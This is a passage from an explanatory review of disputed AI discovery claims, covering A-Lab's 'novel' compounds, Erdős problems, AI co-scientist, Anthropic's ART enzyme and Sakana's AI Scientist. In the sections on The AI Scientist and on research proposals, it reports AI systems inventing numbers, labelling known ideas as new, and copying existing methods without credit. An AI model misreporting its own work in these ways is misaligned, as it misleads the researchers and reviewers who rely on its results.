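Susan Latturner of Florida State University, an outside specialist, agreed with the main criticism. Latturner told Chemistry World (2024) that A-Lab had made several variants of the same compounds and that its software had misidentified them as new, but still considered the approach worthy of a leading journal.

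### The correction of January 2026

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with more data. Ceder acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of rough fits, but it does not justify calling the products new.

The formal correction came on 19 January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, state that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The count changed in two steps:

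- **41 of 58 (71%)** was the original claim.
- **40 of 57 (70%)** remained after they removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake.
- **36 of 57 (63%)** remained after they set aside four compounds that X-rays could not confirm.

By the developers' own standard, 36 of the 41 claimed syntheses (88%) still stand. The paper no longer claims that the compounds were new to science, and its title no longer contains the word "novel".

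The explanation that readers had misinterpreted "novel" is hard to accept, because few would take "novel materials" in a title to mean materials missing from a program's training data. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ was not novel even by that definition, and its disordered form had been in the literature since 1970.

The corrected supplement also lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 44 of the 57 targets. A-Lab had reported making 38 of those 44, but only four of the 13 targets with no earlier report. These figures include the four compounds now considered inconclusive and two made with human help. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that A-Lab was much better at reproducing known kinds of material than at making unfamiliar ones. This may be partly because compounds missing from the literature are harder to make.

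The original figure of 41 novel compounds still appears in the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* and in a one-sentence summary below the corrected abstract in the PubMed Central copy of the A-Lab paper.

### Where the two sides still differ

| Question | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Szymanski and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Were any of the compounds new to science? | No | No longer claimed |
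| Does a disordered product count as the ordered target? | No | Yes, if the composition and basic structure match |
| Do the X-ray patterns require the target? | Known compounds could explain at least 40 of 43 | Yes for 36, unclear for four |
| How many targets did A-Lab make? | 3 of 58 | 36 of 57 |

Much of the gap in the last row comes from the two sides' different rules about disorder. The disordered tin and antimony oxide is a success under the developers' rule and a failure under the critics' rule, although both sides may be describing the same powder.

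The developers' rule is reasonable for judging whether a robot can find a recipe that combines certain elements into one compound, because a limitation of DFT is not a failure of the robot. But Szymanski and colleagues also present their success rate as evidence that calculations can identify materials that chemists can make. That conclusion needs the stricter rule, because the DFT calculations predicted the stability of a particular ordered crystal, and making a disordered one does not confirm that prediction. Leeman and colleagues add that order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so a prediction about the ordered crystal may not hold for the disordered powder.

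Some of the disagreement is about what the samples contained. Leeman and colleagues explained the diffraction pattern of one A-Lab target, K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, as a known titanium phosphate mixed with chromium oxide, which would mean that no chromium had entered the phosphate. Szymanski and colleagues report that, for each of their 36 successes, a satisfactory fit is possible only if the target is included. Their reanalysis deserves somewhat more weight because they had the original data and searched for known alternatives. The critique came out nearly two years earlier, so it does not address the reanalysis.

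The reanalysis still relies on the same X-ray scans. Measuring the elements in individual grains could show whether the phosphate contains chromium, and neutron diffraction can detect ordering that X-rays miss. Without such measurements, fitting the old patterns more carefully can't resolve every case. Szymanski and colleagues also acknowledge that many samples contain prominent by-products, so even undisputed successes were often far from pure.

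### GNoME's novelty and MatterGen's demonstration

Leeman and colleagues noticed the same problem with order in a small part of GNoME's database, and point out that the GNoME paper never mentions compositional disorder. They did not take a representative sample, so A-Lab's two-thirds figure cannot be applied to GNoME's 380,000 crystals.

In *Artificial intelligence driving materials discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri assessed GNoME's compounds and found scant evidence of any that were at once new, credible and useful. They considered the methods promising but wanted more expertise in synthesis and crystallography. Their standard is stricter than GNoME's own, since a stable compound isn't necessarily useful.

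The best evidence for GNoME comes from predicted compounds that other researchers made independently. Its developers trained it on data from 2021 and count later syntheses of its predictions as successes. Leeman and colleagues agree, although the same compounds cannot count as A-Lab's discoveries. The GNoME paper reports 736 such structures, about 0.2% of the 380,000 predicted. This percentage is not a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the rest.

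Evidence of usefulness is at an earlier stage. *Screening novel cathode materials from the Energy-GNoME database using MACE machine learning* (2025) uses calculations to search a collection derived from GNoME for battery materials. Someone would still have to make the best candidates and test them in a battery.

A similar dispute arose in 2025 over MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystals to match a requested property. To demonstrate it, the developers requested a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in Shenzhen made one of its suggestions, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and measured a resistance of 169 gigapascals. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the product was a disordered compound first reported in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data. If Juelsholt is right, the measurement would still be valid, but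 the compound was not new. The demonstration would also be weaker evidence that MatterGen can design materials, because the model might have reproduced a training example.

### Self-driving laboratories since A-Lab

Laboratories have automated more of the work since 2023. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* (Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle, 2025) describes MINERVA, a system that makes, purifies and measures seven materials from five classes, including metals, silica and metal oxides, which shows that one system can handle very different procedures. Identifying an unexpected product is a separate problem, because researchers who set out to make a familiar material already know what pattern to look for.

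*Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* (Anker, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, in which a robotic system tries to make particles that produce a chosen X-ray pattern. Matching a pattern is a clearer goal than discovering a compound, but a match would not prove that the particles have a unique or new structure, for the same reasons as with powders.

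Language models are also beginning to run laboratory equipment. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an agent from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a robot and checks its own work for errors. An expert still has to supervise it. Its checks cover how to carry out an experiment, whereas A-Lab's main errors came afterwards, in identifying what the experiment had produced.

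None of these three systems provides evidence that software can reliably identify an unknown inorganic powder without help. The corrected A-Lab paper recommends adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry and improving how the software handles impurities. Leeman and colleagues suggest growing small single crystals, which give much less ambiguous X-ray data than powders but take more work. They warn that until identification improves, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one, because people will have to check each sample. The best-known study to report that AI sped up discovery by materials scientists has been withdrawn, so it offers no evidence to the contrary.

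Newer language models can propose candidate materials, but few of these are ready to make. The start-up Discovered Materials tested seven models on finding electrical insulators that conduct heat, for use in stacked computer chips. On the company's *Material Discovery Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 4.0 candidates per run that passed the computational checks, and the lowest-scoring model found 1.3. Across all seven models, only one candidate had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory.

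## Finding a known result and making a new one

A-Lab's developers eventually explained that by "novel" they meant new to their prediction software. In a claim of discovery, "novel" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own check.

| Sense of "new" | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| New to the system | The answer was absent from the training data and from everything the system read while working | Search the training data and the record of the run |
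| Unpublished | Nobody had made the result public | Search the literature |
| Unknown to specialists | Nobody in the field had the result, even privately | Ask them |
| New in what it explains | The result gives specialists an understanding or a method that they lacked | Expert judgement, and whether others build on it |

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. A theorem published in a forgotten journal may be unknown to any living specialist, and an observation can sit unpublished in a laboratory's notebooks for years while everyone who works there knows it well. For judging whether a model can reason, it matters most whether the answer was new to the system, while a journal editor cares more about whether it was unpublished.

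### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. The site labeled each one solved or open, with "open" meaning only that Bloom knew of no solution.

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, which cited a paper that solved it. Scientific American reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found papers Bloom hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post.

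The model had found ten existing solutions, so the announcement was wrong only about their novelty. Finding them was still useful, because authors often don't realise that they have answered one of Erdős's questions. Google's Gemini, for example, found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles problem 1089. A search for Erdős's name can easily miss such a remark, because the searcher has to recognise the same mathematical statement in different words. Each find also spares mathematicians from working on a problem that is already solved.

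Retrieval can return only what somebody has already proved, and a search that finds nothing doesn't establish that a problem is open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes an example of the second limitation from Christmas 2025. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, posted online a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős problem 333, presenting it as possibly the first problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted he had made this mistake twice and asked other users to search the literature more thoroughly.

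### The tally of AI contributions

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public page that tracks what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. By early 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October. In the 20 months before September 2025, 111 problems were marked as solved, and some of those were rediscoveries too. Most of the AI help was literature search. In many other cases, models combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

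The headline numbers from individual projects need similar unpacking. The table covers three of them.

| Project | New solutions | Solutions found in earlier papers | Partial or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawhney and Sellke with ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0 | 10 | 11 partial solutions from the literature |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 4 | 9 | |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 4 | | 3 |

The January team ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Thirteen changed status, but only four of those had new solutions, or 0.6% of the problems attempted. Counting all 13 as new solutions would overstate the number about threefold.

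In May a separate DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars each. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, counts these as seven problems, because the nine were formal statements and some were parts or variants of the same problem. The agent clearly resolved four of the seven. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on how one interprets the word "density" in the question, and for the other two it settled only some parts or a variant. Even if all nine proofs are correct, the number of solved problems falls by about half.

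### New proofs in 2026

On 4 January 2026, soon after their Christmas mistake, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution, and Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, confirmed that the proof was logically sound. But being correct and apparently new is little evidence that a result is important. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

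They make an exception for three famous problems, numbers 90, 146 and 183, each the subject of many earlier papers. Number 90 is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows only barely faster than *n* itself, or in symbols:

*u*(*n*) ≤ *n*^(1 + *o*(1))

Here *u*(*n*) is the largest possible number of pairs, and *o*(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Refuting the conjecture requires a fixed *c* > 0 and arrangements of *n* points, for arbitrarily large *n*, with more than *n*^(1 + *c*) such pairs. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

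This result was unpublished and unknown to specialists, and there is good evidence that it also explains something new. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. The work that followed is more persuasive than any first opinion. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the result, and a group of four that included Bloom had used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

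In October 2025, critics who called these systems search engines had a fair point, at least about the ten announced solutions. The new proofs of 2026 made that criticism out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis that November, working with internal Claude models.

Announced successes don't show how often a model can do such things, because developers seldom say how many problems they tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* fixes the list beforehand. Bloom chose difficult and interesting problems from the 652 still open in August 2026, which gave 68 conjectures. Five AI systems had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures (3%), and the others settled none. These rates are low partly because the systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every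 step, and some correct arguments take a lot of work to translate. The two successes could be copies of published solutions only if Bloom, who has more practice than most at finding forgotten papers, missed one.

Even a solution to a truly open problem can be a rearrangement of known ideas. Tao describes a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining published techniques in ways that count as legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

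### AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

A well-known case from biology falls in the middle of that spectrum. In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini 2.0 model. Some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise them, rank them and rewrite the best. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his group had already answered in experiments it had not yet published.

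The question was about cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA. A given tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in several species. Penadés's group had found that this happens because a cf-PICI makes its own head and joins it to tails from different phages, so it can enter any bacterium that one of those tails fits.

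The group gave the system a short brief with the background, the question and some references. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top one was that cf-PICIs reach more hosts by using the tails of diverse phages. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to the group's computers, and Google replied that it did not.

The system had an important clue. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the material it received included a 2023 paper from Penadés's own group, by Alqurainy and colleagues, whose title already says that these elements steal phage tails in order to spread. The tail helps determine the host, which is textbook knowledge. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from phages of other species. The group had missed this for a time because it assumed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage in the same cell.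 It later discovered that a cf-PICI can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés said that everything had been published in separate pieces and the system put them together.

That seems right, and it fairly describes much good human work. If Google's assurance is correct, the conclusion was new to the system, although its main ingredients were not. The conclusion was unpublished, but specialists had to know it already for the hypothesis to be checked against it. This makes the exercise a reasonable test of inference, but it also means that Penadés's group learned nothing new about cf-PICIs from the top hypothesis.

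News stories reported that the system solved in two days a problem that had taken scientists a decade. That decade included the experiments that established the answer and the discovery of tail-stealing, which the system was given in its brief. Someone who knows the answer can also easily write a question that hints at it. Giving the same brief to phage biologists from other laboratories would show how hard the last step was, and giving it to Gemini alone would show whether the group of agents was needed.

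One of the other four hypotheses may turn out to be better evidence. Penadés said the group had begun to work on it but had never thought of it before, so nobody could have steered the system towards a known answer. Google's launch also featured drugs the system had proposed for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that these drugs were already well established in the research literature as treatments for fibrosis.

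### Copied ideas in research proposals

Penadés could say where the pieces of the hypothesis came from because he had supplied one of them. That is harder for a reader with no prior connection to an AI-written proposal. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel and feasible ideas from language models were. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by language models and look for existing work that resembled each one.

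The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step for step or borrowed significantly from one. These documents did not acknowledge their sources, and they got past built-in plagiarism detectors. In controlled experiments, automated detectors were also poor at catching ideas that a model had deliberately copied.

The 24% figure comes from only 50 documents, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. People told to look for resemblances will also find more of them, and human researchers borrow a good deal too. Judging human proposals under the same instructions would show whether 24% is unusually high. The result is still a serious problem for studies that rely on novelty ratings, because an expert who has never read the source will rate a copied idea as new.

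### The enzyme beside the repeats

The most recent of these disputes is difficult because a literature search can't find unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. The new system also has repeats, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

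The company's scientists gave Claude a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search ran for 21.5 hours and took 949 agent sessions (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

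An agent found ART on a detour, while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye", and went on to count the copies. It reported the find only after checking for similar known systems and for earlier papers. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that agents have an advantage here over standard software, which sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and so misses anything unexpected. Human experts can notice such oddities, but there is far too much DNA for them to read.

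The laboratory work supports part of this account. The repeats occur in arrays of 3 to 21 copies, and Anthropic's scientists found that the cell produces a set of distinct short RNAs from each array. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage.

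The claim that Claude worked alone is more accurate for the search than for the study as a whole. According to Anthropic's announcement, the scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), describes a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

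### Mestre's objection and Anthropic's reply

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Mestre is an established specialist and the lead author, with Gao and colleagues, of *UG/Abi*, a paper on a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases. His group first found the enzymes in unusually large phages in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". It had published none of this work, though Mestre says it had known of the repeats for more than a year.

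The group had, however, shared it with Claude. The researchers regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worries that the company trained later models on this material. In the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story, Mestre said the finding matched the group's work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said many in the field knew about these systems.

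Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its announcement had said that earlier studies identified the reverse transcriptase itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a somewhat similar system.

The two sides' claims are mostly compatible. Mestre agrees that the group had not published, so Anthropic's statement about the literature stands unless someone produces an earlier paper. Mestre's account, with some support from Shipman, is good reason to think specialists already knew of the system. In that case, "discovers" would be too strong if it means nobody had seen ART before, but finding it independently would still be evidence of what the agents can do.

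The accusation about training is harder to judge. The run's record somewhat supports Anthropic, since it shows the agent finding the pattern in the DNA and then checking it. Yoon and colleagues also trace that step to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. Even so, something in the training data could still have made the agent more likely to look there. Mestre has established that the group gave Claude the information, but the resemblance is what one would expect if two teams examined the same natural system. By early October 2026, no public evidence had settled the question. An independent search of the training data for the group's sequences, notes and nickname could settle it, but only Anthropic can permit one.

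Credit for being first usually goes to whoever publishes first, and by that convention Anthropic gets the credit for describing ART. Dated notebooks or computer files could still show that Mestre's group saw the repeats earlier, in which case a fair history would mention both groups.

None of this affects how important ART is. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and a co-author of Mestre's earlier paper, reviewed Anthropic's report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Amodei wrote that ART's usefulness in biotechnology, if any, was not yet clear. Researchers described the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, but experiments did not show that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007. The next steps for ART are to test whether the enzyme is active, whether it copies the RNAs from the array, and what happens to a phage that lacks it.

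## Automated scientists: independent tests and the choice of which runs to show

The agents in the previous section worked on questions that people had set, but some developers have tried to automate a whole research project, from the first idea to the finished paper. The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, made by Sakana AI, which also made the AI CUDA Engineer. One of its papers passed review at a machine-learning workshop in 2025, after people had picked the most promising outputs. Researchers who ran an earlier version themselves got failed experiments and invented numbers. Tests from 2026 suggest that newer agents have mostly overcome the programming problems but are still poor at judging which questions and results matter.

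### How The AI Scientist works

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the system. Both do research only in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer.

The first version, from 2024, needs a template, a working program that trains a small model on a standard task. A language model proposes variations on the template, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and scores them from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work. A coding assistant called Aider then modifies the template to run up to five experiments, with up to four attempts to repair each one that crashes. The system keeps notes on the results, writes them up section by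 section in the format of a conference paper, and searches for papers to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the first version's experiments were often short-sighted. The second version writes its own starting program and replaces the first version's fixed plan with a tree search. Each node is one experiment, with its code, results and graphs. At each step the system picks several nodes, repairs those that crashed and extends those that worked. A language model chooses the most promising ones. The search first gets a basic version to run, then tunes it, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best node from each of these four stages becomes the starting point of the next.

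In one run, the system studied whether slowing down part of a neural network's learning would stop the network from relying on shortcuts. The first node built a set of handwritten digits whose colours indicated the correct answer. Later nodes fixed a crash, repeated the test on photographs of faces and birds, and varied parts of the method. The system takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a complete paper.

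### An independent test of the first version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o as its language model. Their topic was reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They had expected to give the system only a prompt, but it also needed some example ideas and a template, which took them 15 hours to write. They supplied two ideas, and the system added ten.

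Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix errors in its own code. With so few experiments, the true failure rate could be from about 20% to 70%. Code that ran did not always give a valid result. One experiment tested e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. The system was supposed to try two, three, four and five splits, but it left the number at two and did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The energy-saving method then appeared to perform better than the standard one, which its design makes impossible.

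The system labelled all 12 ideas as new, including the two examples, which Beel and colleagues knew were not. It also labelled micro-batching, a well-known training technique, as new. In earlier trials the system had rejected some ideas as known, so the label was not automatic. Beel and colleagues blame the novelty check, which seems to match keywords without comparing the ideas. Even keyword matching sometimes missed related work. The paper on e-fold cross-validation cited none of the existing work on it, although Semantic Scholar lists papers that use exactly that name.

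The seven experiments that ran each led to a manuscript, and four of the manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One claimed an energy-efficient algorithm because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious errors. It also recommended rejecting nine of ten papers written by people, although human reviewers had accepted five of the ten.

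Beel and colleagues nevertheless called the system a significant leap forward. The seven manuscripts cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and each took about 3.5 hours of human work, not counting installation. Beel and colleagues estimated that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to write a paper of the same low quality. They thought the manuscripts resembled the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, and might pass a university course if the teacher did not check the code. The test used one topic, one dataset and a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about later versions.

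### Three manuscripts at a workshop

In 2025 Sakana's team submitted three manuscripts written by the second version to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop on the limitations of deep learning at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

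One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two manuscripts scored below it. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first, but the team withdrew it because it had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-written submission. The paper passed peer review but was never published, contrary to the title of Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*.

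Workshops have a lower bar than the conferences that host them, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference. If three submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, so one acceptance out of three is unremarkable for this workshop. The accepted paper was still an improvement on the manuscripts that Beel and colleagues had obtained, which they thought would be problematic even at minor venues. The workshop also suited the system, because it welcomed negative results and the accepted paper reported one. Sakana's team also reviewed the three manuscripts and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

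People also chose what the reviewers saw. Lu and colleagues state that they picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They chose the final three based on whether the idea fitted the workshop's topic, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. They did not edit the ideas, code or text. *The AI Scientist*, from the Vector Institute, one of the institutions involved, describes this selection as an optional way to make the process more efficient.

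Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering the same three papers would still have appeared, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is a good answer to doubts that the system wrote the accepted paper. But checking whether the code implements the idea is scientific work, which the first version did badly in the independent test. The main text of the *Nature* article also gives no count of the discarded ideas, experiments and drafts, so "one in three" is the acceptance rate of a chosen set, not the system's success rate. The team did rule out another kind of selection by stating that it submitted to no other venue.

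### The automated reviewer and the rising scores

Human reviewers can't mark hundreds of machine-written papers, so Lu and colleagues built a new automated reviewer. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five separate reviews of a paper, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. The team compared these decisions with ICLR's real ones. Its human benchmark was a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees independently judged the same papers.

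The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the percentage of rejected papers that it also rejects. Deciding by coin toss would score about 50%.

| | Human committee | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accepted papers that it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |
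| Rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |

The 2025 papers appeared after o4-mini's training data ended, so the small drop from 69% to 66% may reflect leakage of earlier decisions into that data. Sakana AI concludes that the reviewer matches human performance. It does on balanced accuracy, but it errs toward leniency. It accepts about half the papers that a conference would reject, whereas a human committee rejects about half the papers that another committee would accept. That leniency matters when the reviewer is judging a system whose typical paper is weak. The human and automated figures also come from different conferences, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

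They then used the automated reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with language models of different ages. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and those from the most recent models came close to the standard of a workshop paper. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.517). Sakana AI calls this a clear scaling law and expects future versions to be substantially more capable.

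The trend is statistically solid, but it shows only that this reviewer gives papers by newer models higher marks. Newer models may do better research, or they may write more convincingly. A reviewer that reads only the paper has trouble telling these apart. When GPT-4 judged chemistry answers, for example, it preferred fluent text with invented facts. The trend line also covers both versions of the system, so part of the rise may come from the newer scaffold. Experts could test whether the research itself had improved by marking a sample of old and new papers without knowing which model wrote each one.

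### One success in an unknown number of runs

Selective reporting can make an unreliable system look reliable even if every reported result is correct. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system succeeds in 20% of runs, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%. A developer who runs the system ten times can therefore probably show a real success, while a user who runs it once will probably get a failure.

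| Runs | Success rate 20% | Success rate 5% | Success rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| 50 | more than 99% | 92% | 64% |
| 100 | more than 99% | 99% | 87% |

Without *n*, readers can therefore infer very little about *p* from a single success. Ten runs of the 20% system and 100 runs of the 2% system are about equally likely to produce at least one success. More runs are also cheap. Sakana puts the cost at about $15 a paper, which Beel and colleagues find realistic, so 100 papers would cost about $1,500.

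Peer review adds a second source of luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer who submits many mediocre papers can expect some to be accepted, and can report only those.

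Choosing the best of many runs is acceptable in itself. If a proof checker accepts a proof, a hundred failed attempts do not make the theorem less true, though they do add to the resources used to prove it. Selection misleads when readers take the chosen result as typical, or when the score used to choose it is noisy. If the score is noisy, the best result usually reflects luck as well as quality, and its score will tend to fall if someone measures it again.

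### How much developers disclose

The survey of 24 research systems by Ding and colleagues shows how often outsiders can find out what a developer left out. Sixteen of the systems disclose a selection policy, including both versions of The AI Scientist. Twenty (83%) release their code and 17 (71%) release their prompts. The shares given earlier for seeds or run records and for novelty checks are much lower, at 38% each. Ding and colleagues did not try to run the released code, so the 83% does not show whether the results repeat.

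The figure for selection is among the least certain. One person classified all the systems, and a second reclassified ten of them from their abstracts alone. They agreed on released materials in 90% of cases but on selection in only 60%. Abstracts rarely describe selection policies, so the low agreement may be due more to the limits of the second reading than to errors in the first. Even so, the evidence doesn't support a figure more precise than "about two-thirds".

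### Studies that report every run

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) ran a research agent five times in a row and reported all five runs. A person described the area in a sentence or two (societal problems that open data could help with), and the agent chose its own question. The agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. A different OpenAI model criticised its candidate questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. Fujimura registered the rules in advance, including one against dropping or repeating a run after its result was known.

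All five runs produced a complete paper on a laptop, without research advice from anyone. They took 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work to reach a first draft. Two of the five main results were null or negative. In a third, the agent's method reduced errors in tracking crop diversity, but predicting no change did better. A developer free to choose which run to show would probably have picked one of the other two, which reported positive findings about temperature forecasts and wetland maps.

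Fujimura broke the registered plan once and disclosed it. After seeing three results, Fujimura counted an earlier pilot as the first run and cancelled the last planned one. This does not seem to have made the system look better, since one of the two outside AI reviewers gave the pilot its lowest marks and the other tied it for lowest. All five runs were completed, but that is still compatible with a true completion rate of only about 55%. Thirteen development runs came before the five, though Fujimura lists what each studied.

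The quality of the papers is less certain, because only AI reviewers judged them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated all five as good enough for a workshop and gave them an average score of 5.4 out of 10. Muse Wonder was stricter, with an average of 4.1 and a clear yes for workshop level in only three of ten reviews. Neither gave any paper a clear yes for a leading conference.

An earlier project, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, also disclosed its failures. It tried four research ideas with six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three ideas failed, and one led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI agents. If the project had reported only that paper, its success rate would have looked like 100% instead of 25%.

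### Two research questions with known authors

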